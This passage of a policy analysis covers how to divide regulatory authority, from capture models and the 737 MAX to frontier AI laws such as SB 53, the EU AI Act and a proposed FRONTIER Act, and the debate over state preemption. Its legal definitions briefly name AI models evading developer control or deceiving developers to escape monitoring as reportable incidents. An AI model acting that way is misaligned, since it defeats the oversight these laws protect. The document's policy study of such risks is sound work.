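A narrow rule can also lose the support of people who want a stronger one, but safety groups stayed with Wiener when he reduced his demands. Economic Security California Action, a co-sponsor of SB 1047, said in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) that the veto had forfeited the country's most promising chance to put guardrails on AI. It went on to sponsor SB 53. The group gave up little by accepting SB 53, because the bill overrode local rules on frontier models but left other state laws alone, and the group could keep asking for more.

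Groups that want stricter regulation are more likely to fight a narrow rule if it stops other governments from acting. In 2013 a bipartisan U.S. Senate bill would have strengthened federal control of chemicals but blocked many state restrictions. Attorneys general from several states, including California and New York, opposed it, as did many environmental groups. Three years later Congress passed a revised version that kept existing state restrictions and limited new ones. The House approved it by 403 votes to 12. The sponsors had won support by leaving the states more power, although they had also strengthened the federal provisions.

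Narrowing a bill can satisfy one group without satisfying others, as happened when Congress considered driverless vehicles. In 2017 the House passed a bill that would have overridden state rules on how such vehicles perform. It left out heavy trucks, which satisfied the Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers. A similar Senate bill also left out heavy trucks, but it never reached a vote of the full chamber. Safety groups thought its protections too weak, and trial lawyers wanted a guarantee that companies could not use arbitration clauses to keep injured passengers out of court.

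The lawyers' objection also shows why the holder of the remaining risk may still resist a partial rule. A statute that preserves lawsuits is of little use if a contract can rule them out. The 1938 drug bill, by contrast, let doctors keep a power they valued, the freedom to prescribe. State officials have similar reasons to accept a federal AI law that leaves their authority alone and to resist one that removes it. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, sided with the states in 2025 when it opposed the proposed moratorium on state AI laws.

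### Which premises survive

Lighter duties generally reduce opposition. SB 53 lost votes when Wiener added duties, and Newsom signed it after those duties had become much lighter than SB 1047's. Covering fewer firms reduces opposition less reliably. It helps if the exempt firms would otherwise have organised against the rule and if they believe the exemption will last, but it leaves a small group of covered firms with a strong reason to oppose it.

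Legislators can sometimes widen a partial rule later, but sponsors should not count on doing so soon. Widening is more likely if the next step is already drafted and adds duties for firms the rule already covers, and less likely if an exempt industry has had years to grow. A legislature could limit that growth by making the exemption expire unless renewed, but exempt firms would then have more reason to oppose the original bill.

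Those left with the remaining risk tend to accept a rule that lets them act on it, and to resist one that makes them responsible for it but takes away their power to act. Even a narrow bill can fail, as Utah's HB 286 did.

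## Does dividing a risk keep authority from concentrating?

A body that controls a whole risk has to know a great deal about the firms it regulates and has wide discretion over what they may do. Firms therefore gain a lot by capturing it, that is, getting it to serve them instead of the public, through bribes, the promise of later jobs or mere familiarity. A government could also abuse it, for example by turning it against a company that had displeased the president. Supporters of partial rules argue that dividing the task makes each body less worth capturing and leaves it with less power for a government to abuse. This assumes that the authority a regulator gives up goes to several independent parties and does not concentrate somewhere else.

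### Why two regulators can be harder to bribe

Economists have formalized the argument about capture. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows that splitting regulatory tasks and sources of information among several self-interested regulators can protect against capture. *Multiregulation and Development* (Laffont, 2000) explains the reasoning in plain words and gives the algebra of a related model Laffont built with Mathieu Meleu.

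In the related model, a government buys a service from a monopoly without knowing whether the company's costs are high or low. A low-cost company can claim its costs are high and keep the difference, say 100. The government employs regulators to look for proof of low costs, but a regulator who finds it can hide it in return for a bribe. If a bribe of 100 is worth only 60 to the regulator because he has to conceal it, the government can keep him honest by paying him 60 whenever he hands over proof.

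Now suppose a regulator can look for proof in two places, the company's accounts and its factory, and each search succeeds half the time, independently of the other. A single regulator who searches both finds proof three-quarters of the time, so keeping him honest costs 0.75 × 60 = 45 on average. If each place has its own regulator, one who finds proof doesn't know whether the other has found it too. Half the time the other has, and will report it, so the company has nothing left to hide and pays no bribe. A regulator can therefore expect only 0.5 × 60 = 30 from staying silent, and a reward of 30 is enough to make him report. Each regulator earns that reward half the time, so the two together cost 30 on average.

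The saving of 15 comes from the cases in which both find proof, so it grows as those cases become more common. If both always found proof in the same cases, neither could sell his silence, and keeping them honest would cost nothing. But overlap reduces the number of faults two inspectors catch, because they catch the most when their mistakes are unrelated. A government that divides a task may therefore have to accept discovering less in exchange for some protection against corruption.

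*Supervision architecture and regulatory capture* (Boyer, 2013) applies the idea to banks whose riskiness has two parts. A supervisor who sees only one part helps the bank less by keeping quiet, so the bank has less reason to pay him to do so.

In the example, the second regulator is worth having only if his salary and office cost less than 15. If the two regulators coordinate their demands for bribes, the cost of honesty goes back to 45. They may also coordinate badly on everything else, and Laffont regards it as an empirical question whether the benefits of separation outweigh that loss. *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999) finds that in its basic model a second regulator reduces both efficiency and the company's gains.

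Other economists have argued that more officials mean more corruption, because each demands his own bribe. Laffont replies that they ignore that a government would respond by rewarding honest reports. His reply is fair in theory, but few governments pay officials a bonus for each damaging discovery, so the model is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

American banking before 2008 shows the harm that poor coordination among regulators can do. Regulators had too little information about the links between financial firms and did not share what they had, according to Fortune (2018). Firms could also choose among supervisors. In 2007 Countrywide Financial, a large mortgage lender, changed its legal status to escape a federal supervisor that it found too oppressive, according to BSI Economics' *What are the characteristics of a « good » banking supervisor?* Countrywide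 could do this because each supervisor was solely responsible for a different class of lender. In Laffont and Martimort's arrangement, every regulator watches the same company, so the company can't escape one by moving to another.

A government can also divide the work by time, so that one body inspects a firm before an accident and another investigates afterwards. Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, find that this helps prevent capture. If the same body does both, the firm can spread its bribes over a long relationship, and nobody else will look into what the inspector missed. A separate investigator could expose a corrupt inspector after an accident. Canada's transport department once set aviation standards, licensed the airlines and investigated their crashes. Worry about the department's independence became so intense that the government gave investigations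 to a new Canadian Aviation Safety Board.

This result supports a minimum standard with liability above it, because the court that hears a lawsuit is separate from the regulator that inspected the firm. It is much less informative about private holders of the remaining risk, because in all these models a government designs every regulator's rewards, whereas a private auditor's income usually comes from the firm it checks.

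### Watching without deciding

In January 2009, Rick Bookstaber proposed a different way to limit a regulator's power. He had been calling for a government risk manager for financial markets, and a colleague in government objected that the job would concentrate power. Finance makes money by taking risks, so an official who could set risk limits would control the industry's profits.

Bookstaber (2009), in *The Regulator as Risk Manager versus Risk Monitor*, answered that the official need not set any limits. In a bank, the chief risk officer measures the risks and raises the alarm, but the executives decide how much risk to take. A government risk monitor could likewise collect data from firms, look for emerging dangers and make recommendations to a committee with the power to act, perhaps a subcommittee of Congress. Bookstaber compared the role to that of the National Transportation Safety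 Board, which investigates plane crashes but cannot change aviation rules. He expected the monitor to be most useful when many banks were moving into the same product, because each bank's decision might be sensible on its own and only someone who could see them all would notice the danger.

In 2010 Congress created a similar body, the Office of Financial Research, which collects data, reports each year on threats to financial stability, and supports a council of the main regulators. The office could require financial firms to hand over data but could not limit the risks they took. Its independence still drew complaints, including the objection, addressed at a 2017 hearing of the House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations, that Congress had little control over the office because it did not control the office's budget. The first Trump administration "decimated" the office's staff and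 resources, according to *Resurrecting the OFR* (2022).

Sheila Bair, who ran the FDIC during the financial crisis, thought the arrangement was too weak. In an article republished by WWSG, she wrote that the government had clear warnings before 2008, but regulators kept to their own areas and disagreed about what to do. She wanted the council to be able to force collective action when one regulator failed to respond, and she wanted the office's director to have a vote on the council. The Chemical Safety Board's long wait for a rule on reactive chemicals suggests that her objection applies to any body that can only recommend.

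Separating the two jobs may also affect how well the monitor works. *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union* (Carletti, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2017) models a central agency that has authority over banks but relies on local supervisors for information. In the model, standards become tougher, but local supervisors may gather more or less information, depending partly on how far their aims differ from the agency's. For example, a supervisor who thinks the agency is too harsh might not look very hard for problems.

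### Rating agencies

If a regulator has less power, someone else has to make some of its decisions. For decades American financial regulators decided how much risk a firm could take but let private rating agencies judge how safe a bond was. In 1936 a federal regulator barred banks from buying bonds classed as speculative in the published rating manuals. From 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) used the ratings of agencies it recognised to work out how much capital stockbrokers needed, and other regulators wrote ratings into their own rules.

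Bond issuers chose and paid the rating agencies. During the housing boom, banks brought the agencies thousands of securities made from mortgages, and an agency that graded them harshly could lose the business to a rival. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 later lost that grade. Pay was probably not the only cause, since the agencies, like many public officials, also underestimated how far house prices could fall.

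The regulators had not spread their authority widely either. Three agencies, S&P, Moody's and Fitch, issue more than nine-tenths of all ratings. In July 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act made it easier to sue an agency if a company quoted the agency's ratings when selling bonds to the public. The agencies refused to let companies quote their ratings. The SEC required a rating in the documents for some bonds, so companies could not sell those bonds. The SEC suspended the requirement the day after the President signed the Act.

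The Act also told federal agencies to remove ratings from their rules, and created an SEC office to examine the rating agencies every year. Issuers still choose and pay the agencies that rate them. Congress had the SEC study a system that would assign rating agencies to some securities, but the SEC never adopted one. SEC staff fell by 18 per cent in the year to September 2025, and the divisions that regulate investment and credit ratings had the largest losses, according to PYMNTS's *SEC Staffing Levels Dip 18% Under Trump* (2026).

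### The 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long authorised manufacturers' employees to certify parts of an aircraft on its behalf, and from 2009 Boeing chose most of the employees who did this work at Boeing. The arrangement had a practical justification, because Boeing's engineers knew its aircraft in more detail than the FAA's did, and the FAA could not have hired enough people to do all the work. Some forty FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees.

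Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down. The company made the software much more powerful late in development and let it act on a single sensor. Acting on false sensor readings, MCAS contributed to crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided how much training airline pilots would need. A jury later acquitted one of the two Boeing pilots of fraud.

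House investigators found a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of the employees who certified aircraft for the FAA reported feeling undue pressure. Those employees had a public duty, but Boeing controlled their pay and promotions. The FAA had the legal power to refuse approval, but it relied on Boeing for much of the information it needed to decide whether to do so. In Laffont and Martimort's terms, there was no second regulator with its own evidence.

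Congress kept delegation but tightened it in December 2020. The FAA now has to approve the employees who act for it, and managers who interfere with them face penalties. The agency must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates the approval of a critical system. Separately, in 2019 the FAA took over issuing the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing some of them, with the company and the agency alternating weeks.

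### Merging regulators and splitting them again

Critics also doubt that divided systems last, because people often respond to a disaster by demanding that one body take charge. Britain's plan for a single construction regulator is an example. But Britain has both merged and divided its financial regulators within a generation.

In 1997 Britain had nine financial regulators, some of which the industry ran. Firms had sold unsuitable pensions to a huge number of people, and Barings, one of the oldest banks in London, had collapsed in 1995. The new Labour government merged the nine into the Financial Services Authority, which took over bank supervision from the Bank of England in 1998 and gained its full powers in 2001.

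The merged regulator, the FSA, failed too, and admitted in 2008 that its supervision of Northern Rock had fallen below an acceptable standard. It had paid more attention to how firms treated customers than to whether banks could survive a shock. Even after the merger, responsibility for financial stability was still divided among the FSA, the Bank of England and the Treasury, and none was clearly in charge of the system as a whole.

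In April 2013 Parliament split the Financial Services Authority (FSA). The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, now supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, while the Financial Conduct Authority protects customers and polices markets. Reformers had created the FSA by merging earlier regulators, and both the merger and the split replaced a structure that had just failed. In March 2025 the government announced that it would also merge the separate payments regulator into the Financial Conduct Authority.

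The 2013 split also concentrated authority in the Bank of England, which already set interest rates and now oversees both individual banks and the stability of the whole system. Boyer therefore lists the reform as an example of concentration. In *Central banks, regulatory capture and banking supervision reform*, Boyer and Ponce argue that a central bank should watch the system but that another body should supervise individual banks if capture is a concern. *The architecture of supervision* (2019) argues the opposite, that a supervisor inside the central bank is better shielded from politicians and the industry. One strong institution may resist pressure that two weak ones could not, so the number of regulators does not settle this disagreement.

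American experience is just as mixed. A disaster can lead to consolidation, but it can also lead to division, especially if the agency at fault had conflicting tasks. After the financial crisis, Congress considered a single financial regulator and decided against it, but *Reforming the Financial Regulators*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, claims that the Federal Reserve was becoming one in practice. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the government broke up the agency that had both collected oil revenue and policed safety on the rigs.

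### Where AI proposals put power

Curl and Rozenshtein report that people who work on AI policy are divided over whether centralisation makes AI safer. With several developers, one may notice a problem that another has missed, and a failure at any one of them is likely to do less damage. But competition can tempt developers to neglect safety, and a regulator will find it harder to monitor dozens of companies than a few. Proposals for overseeing the developers involve a similar choice.

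In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier AI rules should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. As an illustration, they suggest covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced general-purpose AI. They estimate that five to ten American developers are at the frontier.

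They give several reasons for regulating the company. A threshold based on training computation soon goes out of date. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though it almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Some dangers, such as a spy on the staff or the theft of a secret training method, don't come from any one model. And if a law applied only to models with dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to look for those properties. A company could try to stay under the spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries, but courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one.

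A regulator with this remit would see a company's security, internal research and unreleased models. It would know far more than a regulator that only tested finished products, which would make it a more valuable target for capture. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't say which body should have the job or how much it should be able to demand. Their options range from disclosure, which is close to Bookstaber's risk monitor, to licences and constant inspection like those for nuclear plants. They include the risk of "authoritarian capture" among the questions that should influence the choice. They also admit that they have no very good answer for dangerous systems from smaller developers, so their proposal would leave some risk that no one is assigned to manage.

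Other proposals leave much of the checking to private bodies. The Great American AI Act would have the government license verifiers, and California's SB 813 also proposed a role for private verifiers. A single specialist insurer, modeled on American Nuclear Insurers, could also inspect developers and set their premiums.

| | Who checks developers | Who pays the checker | Where power could gather |
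|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation of large developers | Left open | Left open | In the body that oversees them |
| Licensed private verifiers | Several private firms | Probably the developers | In the licensing office, or in developers that choose their own verifiers |
| One specialist insurer | The insurer | Developers, through premiums | In the insurer, especially if the law requires cover |

Opponents of a single AI regulator have good reason to worry. If every frontier model needed its approval, officials could delay one company's product and favour another's, and they would learn both companies' trade secrets. The government is also a customer with interests of its own. Curl and Rozenshtein mention a dispute in early 2026 between the Pentagon and the developer Anthropic involving domestic surveillance. In a dispute like that, the government could use its control over licences as a powerful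 threat. A single regulator might also be too friendly to the industry. Curl and Rozenshtein cite the legal scholar Tim Wu's argument that highly concentrated industries gain outsized lobbying power and capture their regulators.

The opposite fear is that developers will answer only to bodies they pay. Rating agencies had thousands of customers and still had reason to please them. A verifier with five frontier developers as equal-paying clients would lose a fifth of its income if one left. Private verifiers can, however, hire experts whom a government could not afford, and the licensing office can close a bad verifier. But the threat of closure is weak if only two or three verifiers can do the work, as the SEC discovered when the rating agencies withheld their consent.

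An insurer has a stronger reason to be careful, because it loses money after an accident, though only up to the limit of its cover. If the law made insurance compulsory and only one company sold it, refusing a policy would amount to refusing a licence. A public regulator that refused a licence would normally have to give reasons a court could review, but a private insurer might not. If the developers owned the insurer, as American utilities own the mutual that covers their plants, they would in effect be licensing themselves. The utilities also own INPO, but the NRC could shut a plant that ignored INPO's advice.

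Whichever proposal a legislature prefers, some of these dangers call for changes in who pays verifiers and who investigates accidents. The government could assign verifiers to developers and pay them from a levy on the industry, so that a developer could not dismiss a strict one. A separate public body with no say over licences could investigate serious accidents. By Hiriart and colleagues' reasoning, this separation would make both the licensing office and the verifiers harder to corrupt. The investigator would need a legal right to developers' own records, since the FAA's experience with MCAS shows how little a public body can do with only the information a company chooses to give it.

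## What frontier AI law covers and what it leaves

Frontier AI laws deal mainly with catastrophic risk from the largest developers. California and New York have passed laws that require these companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois has passed a similar one. The European Union also requires them to test their models and reduce the risks. The US government has so far only asked for voluntary cooperation, and Congress is debating whether a national law should replace the states' rules or add to them.

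### Six sets of rules

| | Hazard | Firms | Stage | Duties | Who handles the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident | Developers using more than 10^26 operations, with most duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Development, internal use and release | Publish a safety framework, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | Courts and other state laws |
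| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California | Similar, with faster incident reports | Courts and other state laws |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Severe frontier risks | Frontier developers | Mainly development | Closely related to California's | Other state laws |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society | Providers of models above 10^25 operations, and others the European Commission designates | Development and use of the model | Test, reduce risks, secure the model, report incidents | Firms that build or use AI systems, under other parts of the Act |
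| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Security risks from advanced models | Developers that volunteer | Before release | None | Largely the developers |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Highly advanced AI | Six companies that signed | Company management | Promises only | Largely the companies |

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to an incident on the scale shown in the table. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. A model that gave 60 people fatal medical advice would cause enough deaths, but the definition would not cover it because giving bad medical advice is not on that list.

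California generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. Its law otherwise follows California's closely, though the penalty for a repeat violation can reach $3 million, three times California's maximum. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois lawmakers passed their bill shortly before June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes all three as closely related laws on frontier safety.

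The EU AI Act sets its computing threshold ten times lower, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. It treats an incident as serious if it leads to even one death, and its definition of systemic risk doesn't specify a number of deaths. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

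The European Act is also the clearest partial rule of the six. It requires model providers to give technical information to the firms that build products with their models, which helps those firms control their share of the risk. Other parts of the Act put duties on some of those firms. SB 53 does less to help whoever handles the risks it doesn't cover, though a published safety plan may help a court decide whether a developer was careless.

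President Trump's order of 2 June requires much less of developers. MeriTalk reports that it told agencies to set up a framework through which a developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order states explicitly that this framework does not authorise mandatory licensing. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes it as a scaled-back order that retreated from stricter oversight.

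On 29 September, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). No court can enforce it. A company can decline to take part in the order or the accord without breaking the law, so neither sets a minimum standard.

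### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, would create binding national duties that increase with a developer's size. It divides developers into three tiers. Revenue and spending are totals for the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies.

| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents |
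| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire a yearly auditor, register with the government |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Hire a licensed independent verification organization |

Counting spending brings in some companies that California's main duties miss. A developer that earned $20 million a year and spent $400 million a year would reach the middle tier after three years, even though its revenue would be far below California's threshold of $500 million a year. The same sponsors also used that threshold in the Great American AI Act, a broader draft they released in June. But a laboratory that had spent $3 billion and sold nothing would stay in the bottom tier and would not have to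 publish a safety framework, however dangerous its research.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. That restriction protects companies from growing burdens as computing becomes cheaper, but it suits AI poorly because better training methods can produce the same abilities with less computation, as OpenAI's o1-mini suggested. If a dangerous model were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

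### Frameworks, audits and verifiers

A safety framework would have to explain how the developer identifies catastrophic risks, decides whether to release a model or use it internally, protects the model from theft, and responds to incidents. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for its contents. The developer would be legally required to follow the published framework.

The bill then provides for two outside checks. Each year, an auditor would examine whether a large developer had followed its own framework. A developer could pass this audit by following a weak framework, so the very largest developers would also need a verifier to judge whether their safeguards were adequate.

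The verifier would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to explain what it would do about any problems, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether those steps were enough. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is lower than Shavell's ideal level of care. Suppose a model has expected benefits of 100 and an expected catastrophic loss of 40, and a safeguard costing 1 would reduce that loss to 10. The safeguard is worth buying because it reduces the expected loss by 30 at a cost of 1. But the model meets the bill's standard without it, because 100 exceeds 40. The Under Secretary might correct this through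 the minimum requirements for frameworks.

Developers would choose and hire their verifiers. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had approved proved inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A verifier's main reason to be careful would therefore have to be the fear of losing its licence.

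All frontier developers, including those in the bottom tier, would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having enough information to reasonably believe it had happened. Such incidents include unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers set during training), loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

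State attorneys general could choose to receive these reports and could sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. So a state might help enforce the national rules even where it could no longer write its own.

The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it based on new findings. Violations could bring penalties of $10 million a day. No other federal official, including the President, could use other powers to restrict a model because of such a risk. This limit partly addresses the fear that a government might use safety powers against a company it disliked, though courts ordinarily could not review a provisional order until a final one followed.

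### Why AI use would stay with the states

The sponsors would leave most regulation of AI use to the states. This division makes practical sense because a developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so a state that regulates training affects customers everywhere. A rule on how doctors or landlords use AI mainly affects people in the state that made it, and that state already licenses its doctors and handles its tenants' complaints.

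The June draft would have barred state laws that specifically regulated the development of AI models, while preserving state authority over what happened at or after deployment (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). The bar extended well beyond catastrophic risk. Trahan's office expected it to apply to a California law requiring developers to summarise their training data, and to parts of another on watermarking AI content (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

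The division works poorly when a fault in training causes harm during use. A state can tell a business to stop using a defective model, but only the developer can correct it for everyone. The distinction between developer and user can also be unclear. The FRONTIER Act treats any organisation that builds, trains or owns an AI model as a developer, unless it only deploys the model. A hospital group that retrained a model on its own records might count as a developer and claim that the Act protects it from a state's rules on reporting AI incidents.

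### What the states would lose

The Trump administration first tried to restrain the states without a new statute. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed policy statement that a federal regulatory scheme overrides a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, replied that neither the President nor the Commission had the power to override state law. Broadband Breakfast reports that Colorado replaced its Act before a court had ruled on challenges to it.

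A federal statute would remove most of that doubt. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says that the June draft's three-year freeze on state laws about AI development could override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The FRONTIER Act is narrower but, as introduced, has no expiry date. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose information about catastrophic risks, undergo outside checks on those risks, or report incidents. The sponsors' summary names the same three state laws as targets, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws would survive.

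The bar on state duties would protect anyone who develops an AI model, while the federal duties would begin at 10^26 training operations. Suppose a company used 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model that could help someone design a biological weapon. The Act would impose no duties on the company, and no state could require it to disclose its safety tests for that danger. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold to 10^27, companies between the two thresholds would also be free of federal duties and still be protected from state ones.

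The bar could also take effect before the duties meant to replace state law. Developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks, but the text doesn't delay the bar. The duty to hire a verifier would begin a year after the government licensed the first one able to take on a client. If no applicant qualified, that duty would never begin, and states would already have lost the power to require similar checks. Large developers would still have annual audits, but nobody outside the company would have to judge whether its safeguards were good enough.

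### A failure that kills 20 people

Suppose a frontier developer makes a mistake while training a model that hospitals use to check drug doses. The model recommends too much insulin, and 20 patients die before anyone notices. Assume also that the mistake could never have killed more than 50 people.

This case falls outside the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk, both because too few people were in danger and because a wrong dose does not involve a weapon, a crime by the model or an escape from control. The developer would not have to report the deaths as a critical safety incident either. It would have to report a loss of control regardless of the number of deaths, but the model gave bad advice while remaining under control.

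SB 53 would not require a report either. California could now amend that law to cover such failures, but the FRONTIER Act as introduced would prevent this because it prohibits state reporting requirements for safety incidents of any size. In the European Union, the provider of a model with systemic risk would have to report the same deaths.

The table shows what a state could do after the accident under the three federal proposals.

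| State's response | June draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Trahan's November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make AI developers report failures that kill ten or more people | Unclear | No | Yes, if the law counts as more protective |
| Make developers publish their tests of medical advice | Probably not for three years | Probably yes | Yes |
| Restrict how hospitals use the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
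| Let families sue under ordinary negligence law | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The answers in the second row differ because the FRONTIER Act bars state disclosure rules only if they concern catastrophic risks. The insulin error is too small to count as a catastrophic risk, so the state can still require disclosure. The June draft does not limit its bar to catastrophic risks. Its effect on incident reports is harder to predict, because the deaths happen after release but the mistake happened in training.

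The introduced bill would leave the state with several powers but take away the one that might reveal the problem. If five hospitals had four deaths each, each hospital might blame its own staff, while the developer would be much better placed to see the connection. The bill preserves general laws that do not target AI developers, so a state could try to avoid this restriction by requiring every manufacturer of medical products to report deaths. That would be harder for a new kind of product that no general law covered.

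The 50-death threshold is a reasonable limit for a federal law if another government can deal with smaller accidents. States can do so if the federal law is a floor that states can add to, but if it is a ceiling, only Congress can address the part of the risk it left out.

### Trahan's floor

According to Broadband Breakfast, Trahan's outline of 19 November 2026 would replace the bar on state duties with a minimum standard that leaves more protective state laws in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting. It would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement.

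A court might struggle to decide which laws are more protective. Suppose a state required developers to report any failure that killed ten people but gave them 15 days to do so. The federal Act covers fewer kinds of failure but gives only 72 hours, so each side could claim that its own law is more protective. Congress could avoid much of this argument by preserving every state duty that a developer can obey along with its federal ones.

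The elections of 3 November changed the bill's prospects. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and will control both chambers from January. In September, Saxena reported, Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December. By the start of December he had not agreed to Trahan's changes, and Lau and colleagues note that she might go ahead without him.

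LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, the day its sponsors introduced it. Unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January, so Trahan would have to reintroduce hers. A Democratic House could pass it without Republican votes, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Trahan may therefore have to give up some of the floor to win Republican votes.

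Keith reports that, on a 1 December panel about preemption, Utah legislator Doug Fiefia was not confident that a comprehensive federal law would pass within a year, and Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, did not expect one in that time. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, expected some federal movement but questioned how comprehensive any law would be.

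### The case for one national rule

Supporters of a national rule want to give developers one set of requirements to plan around. Rep. Jay Obernolte promises companies "clear rules of the road" in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In a statement, his office presents a single standard as a way to protect the public without slowing innovation.

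Schruers says that what matters is whether the country has a harmonised approach, not preemption in itself. He fears that states will define AI products differently, and that small companies will leave states where compliance is too difficult. He also points to online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it, a conflict that a company cannot resolve by following the stricter law.

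In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. According to the analysis, states introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law.

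These figures cover state AI laws in general, so they are weak evidence about the FRONTIER Act. Its sponsors name three state frontier laws as targets and would leave most rules on AI use in place. The cost to small companies is also a weaker argument here, because frontier laws put their main duties on firms with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. A better argument is that several slightly different safety frameworks could take up the time of a developer's safety staff without making its models safer. If the states copy one another's definitions, as New York largely copied California's, the extra work stays small.

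### The case for a floor

Supporters of a floor cite Congress's slow record on technology. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that state lawmakers had been a "backstop" while Congress stalled. He objected that the June draft would turn what the states now treat as a floor into a federal ceiling, preventing them from dealing with new harms.

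Butler accepts that a national law could bring consistency, but wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them. He argues that if the federal law were strong enough, ordinary conflict preemption could settle direct clashes with state rules. Conflict preemption overrides a state law when a company can't obey both state and federal law, or when the state law obstructs the federal one. It would not settle the clashes between different states' laws that worry Schruers.

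Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy", where legislators can test ideas for Congress to use. He plans to bring back his Utah bill, which would make large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast notes that these duties fall within areas the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from regulating, though the Utah bill's plan for protecting children could survive. Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers warned in June that technology companies would use a freeze on state laws to challenge state measures in court.

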